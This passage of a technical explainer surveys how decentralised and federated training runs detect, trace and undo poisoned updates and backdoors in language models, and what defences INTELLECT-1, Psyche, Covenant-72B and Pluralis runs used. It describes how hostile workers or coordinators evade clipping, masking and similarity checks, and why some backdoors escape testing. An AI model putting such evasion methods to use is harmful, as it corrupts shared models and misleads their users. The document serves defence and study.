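The *EIFFeL* figures depend on compressing each update to 10,000 numbers, which reduced accuracy by about 7%. Without compression, the traffic becomes impractical. Bell and colleagues estimate 240 gigabytes per worker for 1,000 workers with 262,144 numbers each, compared with about one megabyte for their own protocol.

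The systems also respond differently to a failed proof. According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, one invalid update forces *RoFL* to abandon the round. The version of *ACORN* in the table has the same limitation. If the coordinator can identify and expel the worker responsible, the run loses one round to each hostile worker, or more if the run is permissionless and the worker can return. A second version of *ACORN* removes invalid updates and continues, but Bell and colleagues did not measure its running time, and its privacy proof assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol.

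The models in these tests were far smaller than those trained in open runs. The largest had 818,000 parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter model is 88,000 times as large. *ACORN* needed 296 seconds on one laptop core to prepare a worker's contribution of about a million 16-bit numbers. At that rate, 72 billion numbers would take 235 days per round. A large server dividing the work among hundreds of cores would still need about a day.

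A valid proof also shows only that the update is within the length limit. In the *RoFL* experiments, length limits prevented backdoors on common inputs, such as ordinary handwritten sevens, even when the attacker took part in every round. Backdoors on rare inputs were much harder to stop, so a coordinator needs other checks besides clipping, and it would lose those checks if it relied on these proofs.

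### How a dishonest coordinator gets around the masks

Secure aggregation is meant to hide each worker's update in a sum of many updates, but the coordinator usually chooses which workers are included. If it invents 19 of the 20 workers, it knows their updates and can subtract them from the sum to recover the real worker's update. Bonawitz and colleagues require a registry of workers' keys to prevent the coordinator from impersonating other workers. The registry proves that a key belongs to a registered name, but somebody still has to check that each name belongs to a real, independent party. Daly and colleagues, writing in 2024 about Google's experience, said that defending against fake participants created by the service provider was an open problem.

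The coordinator can also tamper with the model it sends out. Bell and colleagues describe an attack by Pasquini and colleagues in which the server sends specially made models to particular workers to extract one worker's input. For example, if everyone except the victim received a model that produced an update of zero, the sum would be the victim's update. Comparing hashes of the starting weights exposes this attack too. Bell and colleagues' security proofs for their own protocols assume that this attack does not happen.

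Even a correctly computed sum can reveal something, as Shrikanth and colleagues showed with their attack on averaged updates. Differentially private training limits this by adding random noise, but the noise is difficult to combine with masking. Google had phones add the noise when it trained a model that helps people select text, but Daly and colleagues report that the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee. For more than 30 keyboard models, Google's server added the noise, and users had to trust that it did.

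### Google's move to trusted hardware

Google has since moved its keyboard model training from phones to trusted execution environments on its servers, as Daly and colleagues described in September 2026. Before a phone uploads its encrypted examples, it checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use them. A key service, which also runs on trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Outsiders can read the programs and confirm that they add the required noise.

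For the Japanese keyboard model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, more than twice the number of phones the old one had reached in 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor, and its privacy budget (a limit on how much a model may reveal about one person) was a third the size. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed just as well with the new English model.

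Trusted hardware can also allow updates to be checked while keeping them private. A program inside the protected area can examine every update, clip it, compare it with the others and release only the result. Meta's Papaya system already combines phones' updates inside such hardware. Intel's OpenFL uses it on participants' machines as well, so the server can confirm which code produced an update. Google's design also limits poisoning because phones no longer send updates, so a hijacked phone can only supply bad examples.

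This approach depends on the manufacturer and on whoever physically controls the machines. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) warns against assuming that this hardware is secure, since researchers have run unauthorised code in it and extracted secrets by observing its behaviour from outside. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge such leaks as a limitation. A successful break-in would also be more serious than under the old system, because it would expose the examples themselves rather than only updates.

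### Which runs should hide updates

An open run on public text should leave updates visible. Masking them would protect text that anyone can download, require roughly 50 times the traffic of SparseLoCo, and prevent scoring and most forms of robust aggregation. Updates need to stay secret only for the few minutes before the deadline, when free-riders could copy them, and hash commitments already provide that secrecy.

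A consortium with private data faces the original trade-off, and the right choice depends on whom its members distrust. If contracts make the coordinator trustworthy, it can see the updates and use every defence. If the members trust one another more than the coordinator, masking is reasonable, and the simple version is enough if they rarely drop out. They should then test the shared model after every round. If they train only a small adapter, proofs of length are also practical, and would take about five minutes per round on one laptop core for a million numbers. Very small groups gain little from masking, because in a group of three, any two members can subtract their own updates from the sum and obtain the third's.

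Members who distrust both the coordinator and each other have a stronger case for trusted hardware, ideally on machines that none of them controls. Projects that pretrain on public text and then fine-tune on private records can keep updates visible during pretraining and hide them only during fine-tuning.

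## Tracing and undoing damage after an attack

A coordinator that leaves updates visible can store them. If an attack gets past every check during training, the stored updates may show which worker was responsible and help rebuild the model without that worker's contributions. Federated learning researchers have developed methods for both tasks, and for catching an attacker during training by comparing a worker's updates over time. They have tested these methods mostly on small image classifiers.

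### Detecting a worker from its past updates

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, look for workers whose updates do not follow from their earlier ones. If a worker computes its gradient on the same data in two successive rounds, the second gradient differs from the first only because the shared weights have moved. The server can therefore predict it:

ĝₜ = gₜ₋₁ + H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The server estimates H from the last ten rounds using L-BFGS, a standard method for inferring curvature from past steps. Suppose a worker's last gradient for one weight was 0.50, the weight has since fallen by 0.1, and H is 2. The server predicts a gradient of 0.50 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.30. An honest worker might send 0.31, while one that invents its updates might send −0.50.

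The server averages each worker's prediction error over ten rounds. If the averages form more than one cluster, it splits the workers into two groups, expels the group with the larger errors and restarts training from the beginning.

The tests used a four-layer network and ResNet-20, with 28% of the workers hostile. On FEMNIST's handwritten characters, FLDetector caught every hostile worker under four attacks and four aggregation rules, but it sometimes expelled up to 20% of the honest ones. On CIFAR10, with a median instead of the average, it cut the success rate of the *A Little Is Enough* backdoor from 95.2% to 1.8%.

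FLDetector did worse in later tests. Jia, Fang and colleagues ran it against the same kind of attack on three image datasets in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), and it expelled every honest worker and kept every hostile one. This reversal suggests that the scores did separate the two groups but the hostile workers had the smaller errors, perhaps because their coordinated updates changed little from round to round. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), FLDetector classified between 75% and 85% of workers correctly under an adaptive attack.

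FLDetector is a poor fit for an open run. A phone trains on much the same text in every round, but a worker in an open run receives new text each time and takes many steps on it, so its next update is hard to predict from its last one. SparseLoCo makes prediction even harder, because its error buffer tends to make successive updates contain different entries. A worker that poisons only its data also computes its updates by the normal procedure, and Jia and colleagues identify this as a fundamental limit of the method.

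### Tracing a backdoor to the worker that planted it

Jia and colleagues start from the opposite end, with a finished model that has already misbehaved. Their method, FLForensics, needs one input x for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output y. During training, the server saves the shared weights and all the updates every ten rounds. Afterwards it gives each worker an influence score. With updates written as old weights minus new, as in DiLoCo, the score is

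sᵢ = Σ αₜ ⟨∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ), Δᵢ,ₜ⟩

where the sum covers the saved rounds and αₜ is the outer learning rate in round t. Each term estimates how much the worker's update lowered the loss on the bad output, so a high score means that the worker pushed the model towards it.

An honest worker can also score highly if much of its data has the label y. The server therefore computes a second score, s′, from a random input with the same label. Hostile workers should score high only on s, while honest workers with many examples of y should score high on both. The server groups workers with similar pairs of scores and sets aside the groups whose average s is negative. It then flags as hostile any remaining group whose ratio s′/s is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups together.

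For example, suppose two groups of equal size remain. One averages 10 on s and 1 on s′, and the other averages 8 on s and 12 on s′. The overall ratio is 13/18, or 0.72. The server flags the first group because its ratio is 0.1 and clears the second, whose ratio is 1.5.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one of tweets, with 20% of the workers hostile. It classified at least 95% of workers correctly in all 15 combinations of dataset and attack. Even when 40% of workers were hostile, it missed only 5% of the hostile ones. Attackers were harder to detect when they attacked less often, but their backdoors also worked less well. When each hostile worker had a 20% chance of attacking in each round, FLForensics missed 35% of them, and the backdoor succeeded 20% of the time instead of 68%.

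The method does not work for untargeted poisoning, because the attacker is not targeting a particular input. It also tends to flag workers as attackers even when there is no culprit, because at least one group must have a ratio at or below the overall ratio. In a test where the trigger was too small to work, it flagged ten of the 80 honest workers and none of the 20 hostile ones. Jia and colleagues propose first testing whether an input is an attacker's target. This test was right for 96% of targets and 98% of ordinary errors.

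The paper's storage figures imply that its models had only about 50,000 to 1.4 million parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model is about 50,000 times as large as the biggest of them.

Even so, the influence score is the part of this research that best suits an open run. For a language model, x would be a prompt containing the trigger and y the harmful reply. The coordinator would need one gradient on a short text for each saved round, and one multiplication per entry of each update. With IID text, no honest worker has an unusual amount of y, so the second score matters less. A persistent attacker is also easier to identify. If a worker adds a little of the backdoor in each of 128 rounds, the backdoor's contribution to its score grows 128-fold, while random variation grows only by √128, or about elevenfold.

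The grouping step would need to change, because FLForensics requires at least seven workers to form a group, and Jia and colleagues never tested it with fewer than 10% of workers hostile. A single hostile worker among 20 would be an outlier, and if no group had a positive average, the method would have no ratio to compare it with. A coordinator could instead look for a worker whose score is far above the rest, then rerun some of that worker's past rounds before expelling it.

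### Rebuilding a model from stored history

Once the server knows which workers were hostile, the obvious remedy is to train again without them. That is a lot to ask of phones, so Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, have the server estimate most of the honest updates instead. Recovery starts again from an initial model. In each round, the server takes the update that a worker sent in the same round of the original run and corrects it for the difference between the recovered weights ŵₜ and the original ones:

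ĝₜ = gₜ + H(ŵₜ − wₜ)

This resembles FLDetector's prediction, except that the server estimates a separate H for each worker. Cao and colleagues found that using one H for all workers could leave the recovered model little better than random guessing. Errors in the estimates build up, so the workers compute exact updates in the first and last few rounds and at regular intervals in between. They also do so whenever an estimated entry is suspiciously large.

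In one test on handwritten digits, 40 hostile workers planted a backdoor that always worked. FedRecover cut the backdoor's success rate to 1% and left the model with a 7% error rate, the same as full retraining, while requiring 88% less computation and communication from the workers. A proof limits how far the recovered model can differ from the retrained one, but it assumes a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks do not have.

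Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, repeated the test on harder tasks:

| Dataset | Accuracy after full retraining | FedRecover, no attack during recovery | FedRecover, attack during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| CIFAR10 | 66% | 61% | 46% |

The last column matters because a detector may miss some hostile workers, who then take part in the recovery. FedRecover also depended heavily on its settings. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 74% when Khan and colleagues requested exact updates every five rounds instead of every three. With exact updates every three rounds, workers repeat at least a third of their original work, so FedRecover can save at most two-thirds of it.

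Other methods reduce the storage or the number of rounds to repeat. In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) keep only the rounds in which the shared model changed most, and the most important updates from those rounds. Recovery starts from the latest stored model that hostile workers had not affected much, instead of from the beginning. The scheme in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) still estimates updates from stored history and asks workers for periodic corrections.

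### Why removing one worker's updates is not enough

After an attack, honest workers compute their updates on the damaged model, so those updates include reactions to the damage. Replaying the stored updates without the hostile worker's, and without the estimates, would keep those reactions in the model, although in an open run it would require only additions and no new training.

Suppose a weight starts at 0, its correct value is 1, and in every round each honest worker sends an update equal to half the remaining distance. In the first round, the 19 honest workers each send +0.5. The hostile worker sends −9.5, which cancels their combined updates, and then behaves honestly for the rest of the run.

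| Round | Weight in the attacked run | What each honest worker sent | Replay without the hostile worker | Retraining without the hostile worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| No limit | 1 | – | 1.5 | 1 |

The attacked run recovers because the honest workers make up the lost 0.5. The replay removes the hostile worker's update but keeps the honest workers' corrections for it, so the model ends up 0.5 too high. Subtracting the hostile update from the finished model gives the same wrong result.

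Replay should do better against a backdoor with a rare trigger. Honest workers never see the trigger, so their updates contain little correction for the backdoor that could overshoot once the attack is removed. But a neural network's weights interact, and an update computed at one set of weights may have a different effect at another. Wu, Zhu and Mitra, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, subtract the attacker's accumulated updates, which damages the model, and then repair it by distillation, training it to imitate another model's outputs.

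Covenant-72B's aggregation rule scaled updates relative to the median length in each round, so removing one worker's update can change the weight of others. In the 1.2-billion-parameter Gauntlet run, Lidin and colleagues stored the signs of the combined update so that a worker that had fallen behind could catch up from an old checkpoint. That record is enough to reproduce the model, but removing a worker's contribution requires the individual updates.

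### Rollback, replay and retraining

Relying on further honest training to remove the damage is unreliable, since *FL-WBC* reports that an attack's effects remain in later rounds even if the attacker stops. Returning to a checkpoint from before the attack is certain to remove them, but Cao and colleagues object that the server does not know when the attack began. In an open run with a full log, the coordinator at least knows when the suspect's first update entered the average, and the shared weights from before that round contain no contribution from the suspect.

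The optimizer averages and error buffers that honest workers keep privately reflect training on the damaged model, so the workers should restore copies from the same round as the checkpoint or start with empty ones.

Rolling back to the point when a suspect joined discards all the training since then. In Covenant-72B, each round took 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication. An average of 16.9 workers contributed per round, each processing 11.8 million tokens, so 1.1 trillion tokens correspond to about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days. If the suspect joined halfway through, the run would lose about 40 days of training. If the suspect was there from the start, rolling back would mean retraining from scratch.

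| Option | What the coordinator must have kept | New training | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to before the suspect's first update | A checkpoint from that time | Every round since | Harm from hostile workers not yet identified |
| Replay without the suspect | A checkpoint and all later updates | None | Honest workers' reactions to the damage |
| Replay with estimates and corrections, as in FedRecover | The same, plus the shared weights in each round | A fraction of the rounds | Estimation errors |
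| Retrain from the start | Only the training text and settings | The whole run | Harm from hostile workers not yet identified |
| Fine-tune against the bad behaviour | Nothing | A short run | Triggers or behaviours that nobody has found |

FedRecover would have an advantage in an open run because the text is public, so any worker could supply an exact update when one is needed, whereas with phones only the original phone can. But its correction assumes that the gradient changes in proportion to the weights, which is a crude approximation for an update built from 30 or 500 steps. Compressed updates are also missing nearly all their entries. Rolling back is safer when the suspect joined late. When the suspect joined early and the backdoor is known, fine-tuning takes far less computation than rolling back, and replay needs so little that it is worth trying as an experiment.

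If the poison was in the approved text, even retraining will plant the same backdoor again.

### How much storage a full log needs

A 72-billion-parameter update takes 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Covenant-72B workers sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per weight and shrinks an update 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes.

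Each update covered 30 steps on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 11.8 million tokens

A run of 1.1 trillion tokens produces about 93,000 updates. Storing them all takes roughly 180 terabytes, which would fit on ten 20-terabyte hard drives.

| What the coordinator keeps | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Every contributing update, compressed | 180 TB |
| The same, plus submissions that the validator left out | 270 TB |
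| Contributing updates from every tenth round, as in FLForensics | 18 TB |
| Every contributing update, uncompressed | 27,000 TB |
| The shared weights after every round | 1,600 TB |
| The shared weights after every hundredth round | 16 TB |

The coordinator can save the shared weights only occasionally and recompute any round's weights from the previous checkpoint and the updates that followed. The log of compressed updates is enough for this, because anything left in a worker's error buffer never reached the shared model.

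In Covenant-72B, each worker uploaded its updates to its own cloud storage, so an attacker could delete the evidence. To prevent this, the coordinator should make its own copies as the updates arrive and publish their hashes. It should also log the key that signed each update, because an identity number alone might point to the wrong person. Lidin and colleagues note that these numbers can change owners on the Bittensor blockchain.

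### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Tracing a backdoor requires someone to have seen it work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing may never trigger it. In the paper's first construction, a dishonest trainer adds a component to a classifier that checks whether the input carries a valid digital signature and changes the output if it does. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. An examiner who can run the model but not read its weights has no feasible way to find even one input on which its output differs from the clean version's. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of internet security already relies on.

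An examiner who can read the weights might notice the added component. The second construction hides the backdoor even from that examiner, but the proofs cover only simple models whose first-layer weights are meant to be random. The trainer instead chooses weights that only look random. This result further assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

Both constructions give the attacker control of the whole training process. A worker that supplies a twentieth of each average has much less control, and the theorems do not show that it could build such a precise backdoor. They also do not show that a language model can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. They do, however, rule out a general test that can certify any model as free of backdoors from its answers alone.

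In an open run, the coordinator, or whoever publishes the final weights, most resembles the dishonest trainer. If the starting weights come from a public random seed and the run keeps a public log of updates, anyone can apply the updates in order and check that they produce the published model, up to small rounding differences. This would expose a component that the coordinator added at the end, but not a backdoor that arrived through the updates.

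Someone may discover a trigger long after training ends, so the coordinator should keep the log for as long as people use the model. A repair made that late may reach only some users. For example, Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B's final and intermediate checkpoints under an open licence, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

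## What INTELLECT-1, Psyche, Covenant-72B and other open runs did

Researchers have tested most of the defences described so far on small models or with simulated workers. Real open runs have used only a few of them. The teams' accounts of these runs need careful reading, because a team may describe a defence it has not finished building, or use one that nobody has tested against an attacker.

### INTELLECT-1: approved sponsors on a private network

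Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024 (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Thirty sponsors lent machines, and up to 14 workers, each with eight H100 processors, took part at a time. The workers used DiLoCo, taking 100 inner steps in about 38 minutes and then exchanging updates. Each exchange typically took under two minutes within the United States and about eight minutes worldwide.

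The main protection was that only chosen sponsors could join. Some were companies such as Hugging Face, but Prime Intellect thanks many of the others only by their online handles. It may have known who they were, but approving sponsors gives weaker protection than having contracts with them.

All the workers communicated over one encrypted private network. This kept outsiders from reading or altering the traffic, but a hostile sponsor would have been inside the network. Each worker also sent a heartbeat signal every two seconds, and the system removed any worker that stayed silent for six. A heartbeat shows that a machine is running, but a free-rider can send one too.

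Jaghouar and colleagues describe no check for malicious updates, and the workers averaged their updates with a ring all-reduce, which would have made one difficult. In this method, each worker splits its update into parts, and each part travels around a ring of workers who add their own numbers before passing the sum on. Only the first transfer contains one worker's numbers alone, so no participant holds a full set of separate updates. As with secure aggregation, this rules out most checks on individual workers. A hostile worker could also replace the partial sum it receives, erasing the contributions of the workers before it.

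To save bandwidth, workers rounded each number in their updates to one of 256 values and cut off anything more than six standard deviations from the mean. This resembles clipping, but the limit is calculated from the sender's own numbers, so if a worker multiplied its whole update by 1,000, the limit would also grow 1,000-fold.

The run coped well when workers came and went one at a time. In its main incident, four of the 12 workers disappeared at once, training became unstable, and the team went back to a checkpoint. An attacker who controlled several workers could cause the same problem by withdrawing them together. Expelling a large group of hostile workers could have the same effect, so a coordinator that does this should be ready to restart from a checkpoint.

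The finished model performed about as well as Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which had trained on the same amount of text. On MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 37.5% and Llama scored 35.1%. Training among approved sponsors worked, but the result is little evidence of what would have happened if one of them had been hostile. The run began with four workers, each supplying a quarter of the average. With 14 workers, each supplies 7%.

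Prime Intellect's later models add no direct evidence about pretraining among strangers. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to generate reasoning examples for further training of an existing model, and the company trained INTELLECT-3 centrally.

### Psyche: evidence that workers shared their results

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, a network coordinated by a program on the Solana blockchain. At each step, the coordinator publishes a random seed that determines which text each worker trains on. Workers then send one another compressed results. The compression is strong enough that they can do this at every step, unlike DiLoCo workers. An optional setting makes each worker send only the positions and signs of its largest components. This also prevents the crudest form of model replacement, since a worker cannot make its update count 20 times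 by sending larger numbers, but it can still choose harmful positions and signs.

Some workers also serve as witnesses, which report the results they have received. Each witness compresses its list into a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For every result that arrives, several hash functions each pick a bit, and the witness sets those bits to 1. Suppose there are ten bits and two hash functions. Result A sets bits 2 and 7, and result B sets bits 3 and 9. If result C corresponds to bits 2 and 5, it cannot have arrived, because bit 5 is still 0. If result D corresponds to bits 3 and 7, the filter indicates that it arrived even though it did not. Psyche allows a small rate of such errors to keep messages short.

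Training continues only if enough witnesses report. This protects the run from workers that crash or withhold their results, but a file of random numbers has a hash, just like a genuine result. The witnesses' reports therefore show that workers shared something, but not whether it came from training.

To check correctness, Nous Research proposed giving the same text to more than one worker and comparing their results. It expected honest results to differ slightly, partly through rounding and partly because each worker's compression depends on its own slightly different copy of the model. It therefore chose three measures of similarity:

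- The Jaccard index divides the number of elements two results share by the number that appear in either.
- The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between their values.
- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which they differ.

Suppose one worker's result is (1, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0). An honest repeat picks one different position and gives (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0), while a cheat reverses every sign and gives (−1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0). If the Jaccard index covers only the positions that each worker chose, the comparisons come out as follows:

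| Second result | Jaccard index | Manhattan distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repeat | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| All signs reversed | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The cheat looks better than the honest worker when judged by the Jaccard index alone. The Manhattan distance exposes the cheat, but an attacker can make one difference larger and another smaller by the same amount without changing the total. Nous Research argues that it is much harder to evade all three measures together than any one of them.

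That may be true of careless cheating, but the comparison still has to tolerate some difference, which allows the same slow drift as in proof-of-learning. Nous Research acknowledged that nobody had measured how far an attacker could push the model this way, and called practical verification "still an open problem". The design does leave time for a check, because a result changes the model two steps after the worker computes it. Another worker would have about one step to repeat the calculation.

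Psyche began as a testnet open only to approved participants. Its first run, Consilience, was to train a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues later tested had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the plan. They list the run's workers as whitelisted, so the run relied on admission control to defend against bad updates. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research declared the test of the network a success and moved on to comparing data mixtures and fine-tuning existing models.

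Nous Research has since used Psyche to train Hermes 4.3 across 24 nodes. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that this version outperformed one trained conventionally. The comparison shows that the network trains models well, but not whether its verification would stop an attacker. Verification will matter more if outsiders join such runs, because in several experiments with shared fine-tuning, a single participant was able to plant a backdoor in the model.

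### Covenant-72B: open to anyone with the hardware

Covenant AI reported on Covenant-72B in March 2026. Its predecessor was the 1.2-billion-parameter Gauntlet run, which Lidin and colleagues consider the first truly permissionless pretraining of a language model. Covenant-72B is 60 times as large, and its training was also open to anyone who met the hardware requirement.

Gauntlet was in use throughout. It could score individual workers because they uploaded their updates separately, whereas INTELLECT-1's workers had passed sums around a ring. But Lidin and colleagues don't say how many submissions Gauntlet rejected as dishonest, and they report no trial with a deliberate attacker. The run therefore shows that the defences were compatible with large-scale training, but not how many attacks they would stop.

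At least 70 different blockchain identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the number of participants, because identities can change hands. But the true number could be lower, since one party can hold several identities. Turnover raises the chance that a hostile participant joins at some point. If 70 independent participants each had a 1% chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile participant would be 51%, compared with 18% for a fixed group of 20.

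The team had to adjust the run twice. It held the learning rate steady for 13,500 inner steps because too few workers had joined to reach the planned number of tokens on schedule. Later, after about 110,000 inner steps, the loss stopped improving, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. There is no sign that an attack caused the stall, and training often slows late in a run. But weak untargeted poisoning could look the same on a loss curve. Templar Research's *checkpoint one* says the organisers judged the run's health by its loss, its benchmark scores and comparisons with other models' checkpoints.

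The final scores were good. Lidin and colleagues tested several models in the same way, without giving them example questions first:

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Open run | Open run | Open run | One cluster | One cluster |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
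| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8% | 31.1% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.3% | 63.7% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B is competitive with two conventionally trained models of about its size, though both are old by 2026 standards. The gap between it and Consilience, whose MMLU score is no better than guessing, is partly due to different aims. Covenant-72B's training ended with a phase of higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics. Nous Research left such a phase out of the first version of Consilience because it believed the phase helps with benchmarks but may limit creativity.

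These scores are reasonable evidence against heavy sabotage, because a badly poisoned model would not match Llama 2. They can't rule out mild sabotage. Covenant-72B is 2.3 points behind K2 on HellaSwag, and Lidin and colleagues suspect the gap comes from differences in data and training methods. If a hostile worker had lowered the score by a point or two, its effect would be impossible to separate from the effects of those differences.

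For backdoors the scores are almost no evidence at all. Someone's odds that a model has a backdoor, after seeing its scores, should be

(odds before) × (chance of these scores with a backdoor)/(chance of these scores without one)

A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary answers unchanged, so good benchmark scores are about as likely with a backdoor as without one, and the fraction is close to 1. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor before seeing the benchmarks should still think so afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the good chat scores the model got after Covenant AI itself fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens.

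The run also depended on Bittensor, the blockchain that paid its workers. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, after Covenant-72B was finished. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the Covenant AI founder's claim that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept authority over the supposedly decentralised system. Among other things, the founder accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's projects. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied having the power to do so. Regardless of which account is correct, a run that uses payments to keep workers honest depends on whoever controls those payments.

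### Runs on volunteers' own machines

Volunteers were training models together well before these projects. For a 2021 conference demonstration, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues invited people to help train one shared language model on anything from laptops to cloud processors (*Training Transformers Together*, 2021). They planned to publish the checkpoints and optimizer state, which would also give outsiders some of the material needed to inspect a run.

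Pluralis took this approach further in September 2025 with Node-0, which split a 7.5-billion-parameter model into stages and trained it on about 36 billion tokens. Snewin counts 303 active participants and more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors over roughly three weeks in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. The loss fell to 2.75, close to that of a conventionally trained comparison model.

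A program called the authorizer decided which machines could take part, and a "weak form of verification" checked that they were running unmodified code. Pluralis postponed protection against Byzantine workers and checks on each stage's calculations. A code check helps against casual tampering, but unless secure hardware supports it, the machine's owner controls the environment in which the check runs, and the check does not cover the numbers a worker sends.

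Failures were so common in Node-0 that an attack might have been hard to notice. Workers in the same stage split up the averaging of their gradients. With three workers, for example, each averaged a third of the entries for everyone. If one dropped out, its third went unaveraged and the workers' copies of the weights drifted apart. In some rounds, workers averaged with only 10% of their peers. Pluralis let training continue and averaged some of the weights every five steps to bring the copies back together.

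Node-0 removed workers that missed two consecutive averaging rounds. That rule catches unreliable machines, but a hostile worker can take part in every round and still return a false average for its share of the entries. BTARD includes a random test for this. Node-0 also limited the size of gradients in each stage to keep training stable. Workers applied the limit to their own gradients, so a hostile one could ignore it.

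Pluralis later developed SENTINEL and tested it against simulated attackers in separate experiments, which is more than the other teams have reported. Its next public run, Pluralis-8B, finished in May 2026 after training on more than 500 billion tokens. This was the permissionless run with 330 contributed machines that *Agora* describes. But at one point during the run, Pluralis's public dashboard showed the company's own machines supplying 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%.

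If that snapshot is typical, outsiders had much less influence than the number of machines suggests. Even if all of them had been hostile, they would have made up only 8% of the run, though they could still have formed a majority in one stage if enough of their machines had ended up there. Their small share also makes the run weaker evidence that a group of strangers can train a model without a large, trusted operator. A third run, Pluralis-13B, trained on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026, according to Pluralis Research.

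CrowdGPT, a new community project, had a model ready for training in December 2026. The weights are still random, according to the *Crowd-v1* model card, so there is no result to judge yet. The project generates them from a fixed public seed and publishes a checksum for each file so volunteers can confirm that they start from the same model. Regenerating the weights from the seed is a better test, because the checksums are stored alongside the weights and someone who could replace one could replace both.

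The card also gives two model sizes, 657 million and 502 million parameters. The listed dimensions imply the larger number, while the listed file sizes fit the smaller one. The mismatch is probably left over from an earlier version, but volunteers need to know exactly which file they should have. The card doesn't describe any check on the updates volunteers send back.

### The size of open runs

A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

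6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

It gives these approximate totals:

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Node-0 | 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Consilience, tested checkpoint | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
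| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest open pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what xAI had used for Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which finished later, is within that range. Epoch AI also found that the computation used by the largest decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier training had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, because open runs would have to attract far more hardware, but it thinks today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

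Growth on that scale would probably change the threat as well. Each worker would contribute a smaller share, but a more capable model would be a more valuable target. DiLoCo also loses efficiency as workers are added, and by Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, a run with 10,000 workers would need six times as much computation as a conventional one.

Epoch AI does not expect trust problems to stop open runs from growing. But its explanation is about unreliable and mismatched machines, which engineers have learned to handle. The record so far gives little reason to be as confident about machines controlled by attackers.

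### Defences in each run

The published accounts of INTELLECT-1, Node-0 and Covenant-72B mention no confirmed attack on the model. For INTELLECT-1 and Node-0, this is weak evidence that no attack took place, because neither run could detect a plausible but false update. Covenant-72B could detect some of these updates, but not one from a worker that did its assigned training and also added a backdoor.

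| Run | Who could join | Defences in use | Planned or unfinished | Tests against deliberate attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved sponsors | Encrypted private network; heartbeats and checkpoints against failures | No check on updates described | None reported |
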